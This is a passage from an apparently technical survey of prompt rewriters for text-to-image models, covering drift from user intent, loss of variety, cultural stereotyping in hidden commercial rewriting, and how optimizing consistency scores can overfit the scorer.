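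Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a prompt that asks for soft daylight rules out night scenes. But the images also became more alike in ways that the prompt didn't mention, such as hairstyle and background. A rewriter could therefore reduce the user's choice of hairstyles without mentioning hair. The effect may be weaker for typical rewrites, which are much shorter. RATTPO's instructions, for example, set a limit of 70 words.

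OPT2I's higher recall, which measures variety, is compatible with this. Mañas and colleagues computed recall over the images for all 2,000 captions together, so the images for each caption could have become more alike while the collection as a whole became more varied.

Narrowing can also come from the image model itself, so a user who leaves something open may get little variety even without a rewriter. *GRADE* (2024) examined how often different versions of an attribute appeared in the output of 12 image models and found low diversity in all of them. For single prompts, the models showed a default behavior in 87% to 97% of cases.

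Rewriting can also increase variety if the system writes several prompts instead of one. Khanuja and colleagues trained a rewriter to produce a set of prompts that differ in whatever aspect the user names. Across four image models, these prompts gave on average 2.3 times as much variety in that aspect as using different seeds, while agreement with the original prompt fell by less than 2%. Each prompt adds different details, so the user still has a choice.

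### The argument that the loop can't drift

OPT2I and RATTPO both score images against the user prompt, *p*₀, whatever the rewritten prompt says. According to Kim and colleagues, this keeps the search "grounded in the user's original intent". Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The consistency score measures whether the images satisfy *p*₀.
2. Choosing the rewrite with the highest score therefore keeps *p*₀ satisfied.
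3. *p*₀ expresses the user's intent.

If all three were true, the chosen rewrite would keep to the intent.

The argument has some force. Suppose the user asks for a horse riding an astronaut, and the scorer bases its questions on the rewritten prompt instead of the original. The rewriter could then ask for an astronaut riding a horse, which is a more ordinary picture and probably easier to generate. The questions would be whether there is an astronaut, whether there is a horse, and whether the astronaut is riding the horse. All three answers would be yes, so the image would score a perfect 1 despite showing the opposite of what the user asked for.

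When the questions are drawn from *p*₀, the same image fails the one about the horse riding the astronaut and scores 0.67. The user's own wording got the same score in the example from Mañas and colleagues, so the reversal gains nothing, while the successful rewrite scores 1. Scoring against *p*₀ thus removes the reward for asking for something easier. This depends on the scorer, though. Decomposed CLIPScore checks only for a horse and an astronaut, and both arrangements contain them.

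#### Does a higher score keep the prompt satisfied?

Because scorers make mistakes, a high score doesn't guarantee that the images satisfy *p*₀. Even if the scorer answered every question correctly, the search could lose one detail the user asked for while gaining others, because it maximizes an average. For example, if the original prompt about a ginger cat asleep next to a window produces a sleeping ginger cat but no window, it passes three of the five questions and scores 0.6. A rewrite that produces a gray cat asleep next to a window passes four and scores 0.8. The search selects the rewrite, although the cat is no longer ginger. Only a perfect score on every image would rule out such exchanges, and many searches end without one.

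The formal objective allows only prompts that keep the meaning of *p*₀, but RATTPO and OPT2I enforce this only through an instruction to the language model. Maestro is an exception because it compares each new prompt with the user's requirements. A trained rewriter has even less protection against drift, because its images are not scored in normal use.

#### Does the prompt express the intent?

The premise that *p*₀ expresses the user's intent is the weakest of the three. The prompt covers what the user stated and perhaps what the words imply, but not what the user had in mind or meant to leave open. For example, an image of four brown monkeys on a mossy log satisfies the prompt "four brown monkeys", so even a perfectly accurate consistency score would be high, although the user didn't ask for the log.

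Khanuja and colleagues ran into this problem while training their rewriter. The reward penalized any image whose VQAScore against the user's prompt fell below the average for images made from that prompt. Without a separate penalty for length, the rewriter still learned to write overly detailed prompts, because the extra detail didn't lower VQAScore enough to matter. The images then varied in ways the user hadn't requested. To fix this, they let each rewrite add 20 words and penalized any beyond that.

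In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which they knew the user's intent exactly. Each of 1,893 participants saw a target image and had to write at least ten prompts to try to reproduce it. The target stayed the same while the prompts changed, so any one prompt was at best a partial description of what the participant wanted.

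Some participants used DALL-E 2 and others used the newer DALL-E 3. For part of the DALL-E 3 group, GPT-4 rewrote every prompt without the participants' knowledge. For the rest, the researchers suppressed most of the rewriting. They measured how similar the images were to the target, not to the prompt. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2, but hidden rewriting erased 58% of the improvement. The added details may have moved the images away from the target. Participants may also have found it harder to learn from their attempts when the image model received different words from the ones they typed.

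The experiment shows that rewriting can take a user further from a definite goal, and a score based only on the prompt could miss this. It can't show how often a scored loop would do the same harm, because it was run in December 2023 with a rewriter that used no consistency score, and few users have such an exact picture in mind.

Scoring against *p*₀ therefore discourages contradictions and omissions that the scorer can detect. It does little to prevent additions, and it does nothing to prevent narrowing because the scorer never compares the images with each other.

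### A car on a Mediterranean road

It is hard to say whether RATTPO's Mediterranean rewrite of "A car drives on a road" counts as drift. The rewrite makes the car a classic cream-colored one and adds olive trees, lavender, golden hills, distant villages and a clear blue sky. But it keeps the car and the road, and nothing in it contradicts the request.

Kim and colleagues had a language model compare each final prompt with the original, and it found no drift in any of the RATTPO rewrites. That verdict was almost certain for the car, because the model's instructions don't count compatible additions to the style or visual details as drift and forbid marking drift "based on possible unspecified intent". They also allow some omissions, such as dropping a number without implying a different one. The test therefore mainly detects contradictions and lost objects or attributes, and it doesn't show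 whether the user wanted lavender.

RATTPO was maximizing ImageReward here, so a push toward attractive scenery is unsurprising. A consistency score would have encouraged the added scenery less, but would not have penalized it. DSG's questions would probably be whether there is a car, whether there is a road and whether the car is driving on it, and the Mediterranean picture passes all three.

There are good reasons to call the rewrite help. The image has to show some road, and if the rewriter doesn't choose one, the image model will, often by using a default. Many image models also work better with detailed prompts, and a user who typed six words may not care about the rest. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on a family of open image models, gives an even clearer example of useful detail. For "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster", the rewriter added a title, three sections with named laws, labeled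 arrows and illustrations. Much of this is implied, since a poster about Newton's laws should explain all three. The prompt doesn't imply the dark chalkboard background, which the rewriter chose freely, as it did the lavender.

However, the user has lost a choice without being told. With the original prompt, different seeds might have produced a city street, a desert highway and a wet mountain pass. The rewritten prompt specifies a sunny countryside and an old car for every seed. A user who wanted an ordinary car in traffic has to work out why the pictures look like a travel advertisement, and may never see the prompt that caused it.

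The Boogu team proposes that a rewriter should act as a translator and leave a clear, well-specified prompt essentially unchanged, and argues that rewriting can then only help. That would be true if the rewriter could always tell when a user needs help, but a prompt like "A car drives on a road" is clear and specifies very little. Someone who pictured a motorway but forgot to mention it, someone who wants to be surprised and someone who doesn't care could all type it. The rewrite is drift for the first two and help for the third, and a rewriter that sees only the text can't tell them apart.

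It can avoid guessing, though. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend answering an ambiguous request with a varied set of images, an approach they call "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out". A full RATTPO search tries 160 rewrites, so it could offer a few with different settings instead of only the highest-scoring one. Another option is to ask the user. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) describes a system that asks questions when it is unsure and shows the user an editable diagram of how it has interpreted the request.

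Questions take up the user's time, so Pranav M R and colleagues trained a language model to ask those that recover the most missing detail. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model helped users match a reference image more closely than the untrained one, and it asked fewer questions. But the study tested only how well a system recovers details the user has in mind, and a user who wants to be surprised may not have answers.

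### One prompt, different users

A test by Kim and colleagues suggests that the best rewrite of a prompt differs from person to person, so a system needs to know something about the user to find it. The test covered ten people and ten prompts. It used ViPer, the personal preference scorer, which judged each person's taste from eight pairs of images, each with one preferred and one rejected. Only about a tenth of RATTPO's gain for the target person carried over to the other nine (0.021 against 0.197).

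One of their examples is a photo of a vintage camera between two glass teacups in a greenhouse. For one user, RATTPO elaborated the camera's design, including its era and materials. For another, it elaborated the greenhouse, with different kinds and densities of plants. Both fit the prompt, so a consistency score would give little reason to choose between them.

The numbers are predictions, since none of the ten people looked at the new images. More importantly, ViPer estimates what someone tends to like, which may differ from what they intend a particular image to be. Kim and colleagues drew the prompts and the people from separate parts of a dataset and paired every prompt with every person, so the test doesn't involve anything these people were trying to make. Someone who loves moody, painterly landscapes may want a plain picture of a car for a driving-school leaflet, and the rewrite with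 the higher ViPer score would then be the worse one.

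## How far rewriters drift in practice

In 2026, Kim and colleagues checked nine rewriting methods for drift, including OPT2I, Promptist and their own RATTPO. They had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compare each user prompt with its final rewrite, without showing it the method's name. The model judged separately whether the style, entities (subjects and objects), attributes, counts and relations had drifted. The search methods all used a different language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the judge wasn't grading its own prompts.

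The audit covered two sets of 64 prompts. The first set contained hard PartiPrompts, which the search methods had rewritten to raise the DSG score. The table shows the percentage of them that drifted.

| Method | Style | Entities | Attributes | Counts | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAG | 15.6 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 10.9 | 31.3 |
| Promptist | 7.8 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| OPT2I | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
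| OPRO | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing without feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RATTPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The audit used 64 prompts, so 37.5% is 24 prompts and 1.6% is one. A sample this small can't distinguish OPT2I from RATTPO, and even a result of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4.6%.

Drift was much rarer in the second set, which held short prompts such as "A bird sits on a branch". PAG's highest rate was 6.3%, for attributes, and Promptist's was 4.7%, for relations. The search methods tested on this set had no drift. A short prompt contains less that a rewriter can lose, but the scoring also lowers the rates. If a prompt specified no number, for example, the judge could answer "not applicable" for counts, and Kim and colleagues treated that answer as no drift. The same rule affects the hard prompts. If only half of them specified a number, PAG's seven count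 errors would be 22% of the cases where such an error was possible, rather than 10.9%.

The two trained rewriters in the audit, PAG and Promptist, had higher drift rates, but this doesn't show that training causes drift. Promptist is a version of GPT-2, a far weaker language model than GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no detected drift even when it paraphrased without feedback. The audit included no trained rewriter based on a recent language model.

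The table may also understate how often the trained rewriters drift in normal use, when they rewrite a prompt only once. Kim and colleagues kept only the best-scoring of each rewriter's 16 versions, and a version that dropped an object would usually score lower.

### What the judge could and couldn't detect

The judge's instructions are inconsistent about omissions. They define drift in entities, attributes and style as removing or contradicting something in the user prompt. But the final rule allows a "yes" only for contradictions and requires a "no" when the new prompt leaves something unspecified. Promptist's raccoon prompt, which left out the garbage bag, counts as drift under the definition but not under the rule. The reported rates for omissions may therefore be too low.

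The judge also received only text, so it couldn't detect when a faithful prompt had produced an image with a missing object, or when the images for one prompt had become more alike. Compatible additions, such as the lavender in RATTPO's car prompt, didn't count either.

Additions can be very common. In the experiments for *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B revised prompts whose images had failed. The user prompts had a median length of 10 words, and the revisions had 22 to 25. Between 59% and 74% of the revisions included a setting or lighting that the user hadn't requested. The instructions asked for a fuller description of the scene, so other rewriters may add less. Still, a rewriter could add something to most prompts and pass Kim and colleagues' audit with no faults recorded.

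### Longer prompts, higher scores

In OPT2I, Llama 2 scored better than GPT-3.5, and its rewrites were longer and less similar to the user prompt. In each round of the search, Mañas and colleagues measured the rewrites' average length in characters and the similarity between CLIP text embeddings of the rewrites and the user prompt. Length and similarity leveled off only near the limit of 30 rounds.

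CLIP similarity to the user's prompt is an imperfect measure of drift. Adding a harmless explanation of how a horse could ride an astronaut lowers the similarity, while swapping the horse and the astronaut may hardly change it, because CLIP is poor at representing who does what. The averages also include the many rewrites that OPT2I tried and discarded. They show that the higher-scoring language model's rewrites were further from the user's words, but not that they were further from the user's intent.

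Some individual rewrites show how a small departure from the prompt can raise the score. One changed "a flower" to "a vibrant flower arrangement", and another changed it to "a vase filled with fresh blossoms". Both make the image model less likely to leave out the flower, and either picture would pass the question "Is there a flower?", even though someone who wanted a single flower would get several.

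### Where the departures come from

Many departures are changes that a rewriter makes regardless of the request. Promptist learned from other people's prompts to add terms such as "Trending on artstation". Such changes can also come from the instructions a rewriter is given. Maestro's first rewrite, for example, follows Google's general advice that a prompt should have a subject, a context and a style.

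Wan and colleagues give an example in which the user asked for a studio close-up of an antique book and specified the words on the cover and the lettering. The first rewrite placed the book on a polished mahogany table, with dust in the light and an oak bookshelf behind it. It also described the book as "lying open", although the user wanted to see the cover. The instructions allowed the language model to leave a satisfactory prompt unchanged, but it elaborated this fairly specific one.

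Deliberately unrealistic requests cause a different problem. Wan and colleagues found that a language model may conclude that a fantastical scene is illogical or conflicts with its knowledge of the world, and then propose a "fix" that gives the user something else. Reasoning about a prompt helps with puzzles and implied details, but it can do harm when the user wants an impossible scene.

Repeated editing can increase drift, because Maestro builds each new prompt on the best one so far. If each round independently had a 5% chance of introducing a lasting departure from the original prompt, the chance of at least one departure after four rounds would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

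Questions based on the user prompt can help keep an odd request from being lost in rewriting. One user asked for square red apples on a tree with circular green leaves, and the image model drew ordinary round apples. The image failed the question about the apples' shape, so Maestro's critic suggested cuboid apples, and the next prompt included them. Without that question, a language model might have accepted the round apples as more sensible.

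### Checking the rewrite before making an image

Maestro's main protection against drift is a check on the text of every new prompt. A language model decides whether the new prompt satisfies each question drawn from the user prompt. If it doesn't, the model may change only the part that caused the problem. The check repeats until no change is needed or it reaches its limit, three by default.

This can restore a missing object or undo a "fix" to a fantastical request. It is much weaker against additions, because an added mahogany table violates none of the user's requirements unless a question concerns the background. One of the questions for the antique book was about whether the background was uncluttered and suited to a studio, so the check might have removed the bookshelf. That question goes slightly beyond the user's words, so a check can cover some of what a prompt implies.

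The check's measured benefit is small. Wan and colleagues compared Maestro with and without it, using a multimodal judge that chose between each system's image and one made from the user prompt. On a scale from −10 to 10, based on ten trials per pair, the two versions averaged 5.88 and 5.84. When the judge compared them directly, it chose the version with the check by a modest margin. The DSG score improved more clearly, but some of that improvement is expected because the check and the DSG score use the same kind of questions. The comparison measured image quality and did not count the departures the check caught.

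### Leaving good prompts alone

*Boogu-Image-0.1* criticizes rewriters that expand every prompt. Its remedy is to rewrite only when a prompt needs it, using a reasoning model that resolves ambiguities before it writes. Given "draw the result of 7 × 8", for example, the rewriter has to work out that the picture should show 56.

The published results support rewriting in general more than they support this particular rule. On the English prompts of Qwen-Image-Bench, the base model scored 53.73 overall with the reasoning rewriter and 51.00 without it. Alignment rose from 52.62 to 55.58, and creativity from 47.52 to 56.24. The much larger gain in creativity suggests that the rewriter adds new ideas as well as translating the user's. That may be welcome for open-ended prompts, but it is hard to reconcile with the team's description of the rewriter as "a translator, not an enhancer". The averages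 also don't measure how often the rewriter left a good prompt unchanged.

Wu and colleagues' tests of VisualPrompter come closer to isolating the benefit of rewriting only when needed. Most of the harm from direct rewriting disappeared when prompts that already worked were left unchanged.

The Boogu team makes a deliberate exception for unsafe requests, which the rewriter changes even when they are perfectly clear. They compare rewriting with no rewriting using an advantage score:

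advantage = (wins + ties) / (losses + ties)

A score above 1 favors rewriting, but the score for unsafe prompts was below 1. The team attributes this to the rewriter removing content that the user had asked for. Such removal counts as drift, as either a contradiction or an omission, even though the system's operator wants it.

### Training on rewrites that went wrong

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, trained a rewriter to avoid mistakes that become obvious only in an image. Their example is "a glass of water turned upside down". A language model working only with text may describe water suspended in mid-air, which reads well but is physically impossible. Their method, FaithRewriter, builds its training data in four steps:

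1. A language model expands the user prompt, and an image model makes an image from the result.
2. A multimodal model compares the image with the user prompt. If there is a clear failure, it identifies the part of the expanded prompt that caused it. Otherwise, the researchers discard the example.
3. The multimodal model corrects the expanded prompt. Its instructions forbid removing secondary objects, changing attributes or adding unrelated details.
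4. The image model makes a second image. The example stays in the training data only if a judge finds that the new image fixes the error, preserves the original request and introduces no new errors.

A small language model first learns to imitate the corrected prompts, then learns to prefer each one to its flawed version using DPO, the method Chen and colleagues used. The flawed prompt makes a better rejected example than the user's short prompt would, because it is long and detailed like the corrected one. If every preferred prompt were longer than the rejected one, the rewriter might just learn to write more.

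Liu and colleagues tested the method on dense prompts with ten questions each. Three multimodal models answered the questions based on images generated by Qwen-Image. The table gives the scores, out of 100, for rewriters based on the same 8-billion-parameter language model.

| Prompt from | Gemini | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 62.1 | 60.3 | 64.4 |
| Untrained rewriter | 59.7 | 61.3 | 70.8 |
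| Rewriter trained on uncorrected rewrites | 68.8 | 69.4 | 75.7 |
| RePrompt | 69.2 | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| FaithRewriter | 74.8 | 73.7 | 78.9 |

With Gemini as the judge, training on ordinary rewrites gave a little over half of the total gain, and the corrections gave the rest. A separate rating of textual alignment suggests that the corrections also matter for drift. With GPT-4o as the judge, the alignment rating fell from 3.94 for the user prompts to 3.81 after training on uncorrected rewrites, but rose to 4.10 with FaithRewriter. The three scores were in the same order with the other two judges.

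The test favors FaithRewriter somewhat, because its training and test prompts come from the same project and focus on the same kinds of failure. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On SpatialGenEval, which has complex spatial prompts, FaithRewriter raised the score from 63.1 with the user prompts to 70.8, with the largest gain for objects partly hidden behind others. The GenEval score rose only from 0.87 to 0.89.

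Dense prompts are also a poor test for unwanted additions because they leave the rewriter less to invent. A method that treats physically impossible images as failures could wrongly change a fantastical request into a realistic one. For example, whoever wrote the prompt about the upside-down glass might want the water to stay in it, and the check on the original request can't help if the prompt doesn't make this clear.

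After training, FaithRewriter runs without generating images or checking its rewrites. This makes it fast, but any new tendency it has learned will affect the user's results without being caught.

### Putting the drift back in

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* gives an unusually direct measure of the harm from extra scenery. Its experiments train the image model, so they apply to prompt rewriting only by analogy.

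Hindsight Twins (HinT) separates a correction from the other details in a prompt. If an image shows three monkeys instead of four, a vision-language critic writes a fuller prompt with a gap for the number. The gap is filled with "four" to give the corrected prompt and with "three" to describe the failed image. The image model then learns from the difference between its predictions for the two prompts. Other details, such as a mossy log, appear in both prompts, so their effect largely cancels out.

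To measure the harm, the researchers restored different amounts of the canceled scenery to the training signal, using both an ordinary critic and one they had told to put warm sunset light in every revision. The scores are geometric-mean Soft-TIFA out of 100 on *GenEval 2* prompts.

| Drift restored | Score, ordinary critic | Score, sunset critic | Sunset images, sunset critic |
|---|---|---|---|
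| Before training | 19.6 | 19.6 | 2.2% |
| 0 (HinT) | 30.7 | 30.2 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 30.1 | 28.2 | 95.4% |
| 1.0 | 28.9 | 23.6 | 99.5% |
| 2.0 | 26.5 | 16.0 | 99.6% |

With the sunset critic, the smallest amount of drift put a sunset in almost every image but lowered the score by only two points. A developer who watched only the score would have seen a model much better than before training. Larger amounts lowered the score more, and the largest left the model worse than before training.

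The useful and unwanted parts of a rewrite are hard to separate by controlling length alone. One set of instructions asking the critic for shorter revisions reduced the median length from 23 words to 15, but a model trained directly on those revisions still put sunset light in 75.5% of its images. Stricter limits made HinT less effective, because the correction worked better within a full description of the scene.

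A trained prompt rewriter could learn a critic's habits in the same way. FaithRewriter's first training stage doesn't protect against this, because the rewriter learns to imitate the whole corrected prompt. The second stage offers some protection, because the corrected prompt is a revision of the flawed one and much of the scenery should appear in both.

### Hidden rewriting in commercial systems

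Several commercial systems, including DALL-E 3, GPT-Image-1.5 and Imagen 4, rewrite prompts before making an image. There is no public evidence that these three systems' rewriters were optimized on a consistency score, so we can't infer from their behavior what repeatedly rewriting prompts to raise that score would do. Their behavior is still evidence of how rewriting affects people who may not know it is happening. Users usually can't turn rewriting off, and they can see the rewritten prompts through the API but not on the websites.

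#### Rewriting and cultural stereotypes

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examined all three systems with a set of prompts called WORLDVIEW. The set starts with 280 English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room". Each also appears with a place added and in a language associated with that place, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. With 15 languages and 31 pairings of language and place, plus the originals, this makes 280 × 32 = 8,960 prompts.

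To measure how much the place changed the rewrite, Urman and colleagues compared the embeddings of two rewritten prompts:

markedness = 1 − cos(rewrite with no place, rewrite with the place)

Rewrites for the United States were closest to those for prompts that named no place, while rewrites for non-Western and non-English-speaking places were much further away. A large distance isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Italy may well differ from one elsewhere, but the uneven distances raise the concern that some places count as normal and others as exotic.

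A second measure tests whether the rewriter reduces a place to a small stock of words:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

*Prevalence* is the share of the words added for a place that are distinctive to it. *Spread* is the share of the place's prompts, across subjects such as transport and religion, that gain at least one of its ten most distinctive words. If 252 of the 280 prompts for a place gain one, the spread is 0.9.

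Urman and colleagues say that they chose a simple average of the two measures to penalize places that score high on only one, but values of 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.5, the same as two values of 0.5. A geometric mean would give 0.3 for the first pair. The flattening score therefore needs support from their third step, in which they read the 20 most distinctive words for each place and system and found recognizable stereotypes for non-Western and non-English-speaking places.

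To test whether the stereotypes came from the rewriting or from the image models themselves, Urman and colleagues gave original prompts and GPT-Image's rewrites of them to two image models with no rewriter of their own, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. They kept all other settings the same, had a vision-language model describe the images, and compared the words in its descriptions. They conclude that the rewriting itself causes some of the stereotyping.

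The causal test was narrower than the audit, using the rewriter from only one of the three systems and only English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. The result is strong evidence that a rewriter can introduce stereotypes, but it doesn't establish how much of the stereotyping in the other systems or languages comes from rewriting.

A consistency score would probably miss this kind of drift, because a stereotyped image of a living room in Italy still shows a living room. Familiar symbols might even make it easier for a VQA model to recognize the country. The user loses the more ordinary rooms that also fit the prompt.

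#### Rewriting and a definite goal

Jahani and colleagues measured how much hidden rewriting hinders users with a definite goal by asking people to reproduce a target image. They registered the plan in advance and recruited 2,059 people through Prolific, an online research platform. They randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged.

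The final analysis covered 18,560 prompts. Rewriting reduced the newer model's improvement by 58%. For example, if the model had brought the images 10 points closer to the target without rewriting, it would have brought them only 4.2 points closer with it.

The study's design could make the estimate too low in two ways. The hidden instruction may not have stopped all rewriting, so the comparison group may have suffered some of the same harm. The analysis also left out people who submitted fewer than ten prompts, repeated one prompt five or more times in a row, or didn't finish the survey. If hidden rewriting frustrated some participants into giving up, the results would omit the people it affected most.

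## How a score can rise while the image gets no better

A rewriter can keep the user's meaning and still *overfit the scorer*, which means raising the consistency score through the scorer's errors or gaps instead of through more faithful images. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target.

To see why, split the average score of each rewrite into two parts:

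score = faithfulness + error

The error here is the part that persists with new seeds, such as a VQA model's habit of passing images with the wrong count. (Luck with seeds is a separate problem.) The highest score tends to go to a rewrite with high faithfulness and a flattering error. If the two parts vary independently across rewrites and follow bell curves, the expected share of the gain that is real is

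real share = *V*(faithfulness) / [*V*(faithfulness) + *V*(error)]

where *V* is the variance across rewrites. If the rewrites differ as much in error as in faithfulness, only half of the gain is real, no matter how many rewrites the search tries. In this mild case the images still improve, but by less than the score does. They can also get worse, if the changes that raise the score begin to harm the picture.

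Overfitting is different from drift, which concerns the rewritten prompt and not the scorer. RATTPO added lavender fields to a prompt for a car on a road. This may be drift, but a scorer that finds the car and the road has made no mistake. By contrast, one OPT2I rewrite changed "four teacups surrounding a kettle" to "surround a kettle placed at the center with four teacups". The meaning stayed the same, but the rewrite got a perfect score for images with the wrong number of cups.

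### The teacups and the toilet

All the optimized prompts for the teacups got a perfect DSG score, which a single "no" on any of the four images would have prevented. So either no question covered the number of cups, or the VQA model answered "yes" when the number was wrong. The second is more likely, because DSG's questions rarely miss part of a prompt, while InstructBLIP, the VQA model in OPT2I, often miscounts.

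This mistake may not be what raised the score. Putting the kettle at the center could have improved the arrangement, with the count wrong both before and after. But the mistake still ended the search before OPT2I found a prompt that produces four cups.

The second case comes from a search that optimized decomposed CLIPScore for a prompt about a toilet. Mañas and colleagues show, in order, each rewrite that beat the best score so far. The images matched the request increasingly well until about the sixth row of the series. After that, the score kept rising, but the rewrites overemphasized some elements and the images degenerated.

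This problem is caused by the scorer's first step, which splits the prompt into noun phrases, so a picture can lose its arrangement without lowering the score. The second step, CLIPScore, probably made this worse, because making an object more prominent may keep raising its score well beyond the point where people can recognize it.

Mañas and colleagues chose both cases as illustrations, so the examples don't indicate how often this happens. But the researchers warn that optimizing such scores may make the scorers' failures worse, by finding prompts whose images meet the requirements "in an adversarial way".

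### Costs outside the score

Precision and recall can reveal changes that a consistency score doesn't measure. Both use a pretrained network to turn images into vectors, then check how close the vectors are. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real photographs, and recall is the share of real photographs that lie close to generated images. A model that made the same realistic picture of a dog every time would have high precision and almost no recall.

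Mañas and colleagues computed both measures for the MSCOCO captions, using the networks Inception-v3 and CLIP. The table gives percentages, and "dCS" stands for decomposed CLIPScore.

| Image model and rewriter | Scorer | Precision, Inception | Precision, CLIP | Recall, Inception | Recall, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM-2.1, user prompts | – | 81.6 | 85.9 | 47.2 | 22.8 |
| LDM-2.1, Llama 2 | dCS | 70.7 | 81.0 | 55.6 | 30.0 |
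| LDM-2.1, Llama 2 | DSG | 79.0 | 84.3 | 54.4 | 27.0 |
| LDM-2.1, GPT-3.5 | dCS | 74.9 | 84.0 | 53.9 | 27.3 |
| LDM-2.1, GPT-3.5 | DSG | 80.3 | 85.4 | 50.5 | 21.7 |
| CDM-M, user prompts | – | 82.2 | 85.6 | 38.8 | 26.0 |
| CDM-M, Llama 2 | dCS | 77.1 | 80.9 | 45.4 | 29.5 |
| CDM-M, Llama 2 | DSG | 79.6 | 82.5 | 39.9 | 25.0 |

Optimizing decomposed CLIPScore lowered precision more than optimizing DSG did in every comparison, whether precision was computed from Inception or CLIP vectors. The largest drop was 10.9 points, with Llama 2 and LDM-2.1. Recall rose in every run when computed from Inception vectors, but fell slightly in two of the three DSG runs when computed from CLIP vectors.

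FID was 34.6 both before and after the run in which precision fell the most. FID combines realism and variety in one number, so a gain in one can hide a loss in the other.

The difference between the scorers suggests that decomposed CLIPScore leaves the search freer than DSG does to move away from realistic images. This would fit CLIPScore's sensitivity to style, since a new style doesn't raise a DSG score unless one of its questions is about that style.

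However, the DSG searches were also shorter, and OPT2I never changed the roughly 40% of captions that already had a perfect score. If the whole 2.6-point loss of precision came from the other 60%, precision for those captions fell by about 4.3 points (2.6/0.6). That is still much less than 10.9, but many of these searches ended early, unlike those on decomposed CLIPScore. Some of the difference may therefore come from the amount of rewriting rather than the scorer.

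Lower precision doesn't prove overfitting either, because a painting can show everything in the caption and still look nothing like a photograph.

### Is searching over prompts safer?

Searching over prompts seems safer than adjusting pixels or training the image model on the score, because it can reach only the images that an unmodified model makes from readable text. A search over individual pixels could find meaningless patterns that happen to score high, and training on the score can change everything the model produces.

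Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, make a similar argument about searching over seeds with the prompt unchanged. They call overfitting in such a search *verifier hacking*. In their view, the selected images stay within the range the model learned to produce, but they shift toward whatever the scorer rates highly.

Their results with FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, support this. For each prompt, they generated images from many seeds, kept the highest-scoring one and then evaluated it with other metrics. LLM Grader is a multimodal model's overall rating out of 100.

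| Score used to choose the image | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | LLM Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Choosing by either aesthetic score or CLIPScore slightly lowered the other, but the overall rating rose in every row.

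More searching doesn't necessarily lower other scores much further. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) chose images from another model, Infinity-2B, by aesthetic score. CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.68 when they chose among 54 images and to 0.67 when they chose among 390. They also found that the best score grows with the logarithm of the number of images, so each doubling adds about the same amount. This limits how far a simple search can raise any score.

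But these results mostly concern how bad the selected images can get. A search can still choose, from among the image model's ordinary mistakes, the ones that the scorer misses. Suppose that an image has a 10% chance of showing exactly four teacups, whatever the wording. The VQA model passes every correct image and 40% of the wrong ones, and all the other questions pass. The chance that an image gets a perfect score is then

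0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46

The chance that all four images for a rewrite pass is 0.46⁴, or about 4.5%, so the search would need about 22 rewrites on average to find a perfect score. Only 22% (0.1/0.46) of the images that pass are correct, so the winning prompt would average fewer than one correct image out of four. Testing the prompt on new seeds would reveal some of the problem, because the score would drop back to about 46%, but most of the images that passed would still be wrong.

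The seed experiments may also overstate how safe a prompt search is. Changing the prompt changes the request itself, so it can produce a much wider range of images than changing the seed, and Mañas and colleagues suggest that their rewrites steered the image model away from its usual output. A readable prompt could even include something that wrongly raises the score, such as a sign that names a missing object.

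Images can also lose variety while staying within the model's normal range. When Ma and colleagues selected a simpler model's images by how confidently a classifier recognized the requested category, the images became more alike as the search grew.

Training the image model on such scores can do more damage. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on a human-preference score, on two consistency scores and on a combination, and every version produced distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets or duplicated limbs. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on CLIP alone. Its CLIP score rose by 7.27%, but two human-preference scores fell by 2.78% and 4.38%.

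Although a trained rewriter can't distort the image model in this way, it can learn wording that exploits a scorer and apply it to every request.

### Possible remedies

#### Finer questions

A scorer that asks about each detail separately leaves fewer ways to raise the score without improving the image. The closest test of this for prompt rewriters is OPT2I's comparison of DSG with decomposed CLIPScore. Precision fell less with DSG, the finer scorer, but its searches were also shorter, which may explain some of the difference.

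Finer questions also need a model that can answer them. In the 2026 tests of RATTPO, Kim and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna both to write the DSG questions and to answer them. GPT-6 Luna should make far fewer counting mistakes than InstructBLIP, but the tests did not measure how much overfitting this prevents.

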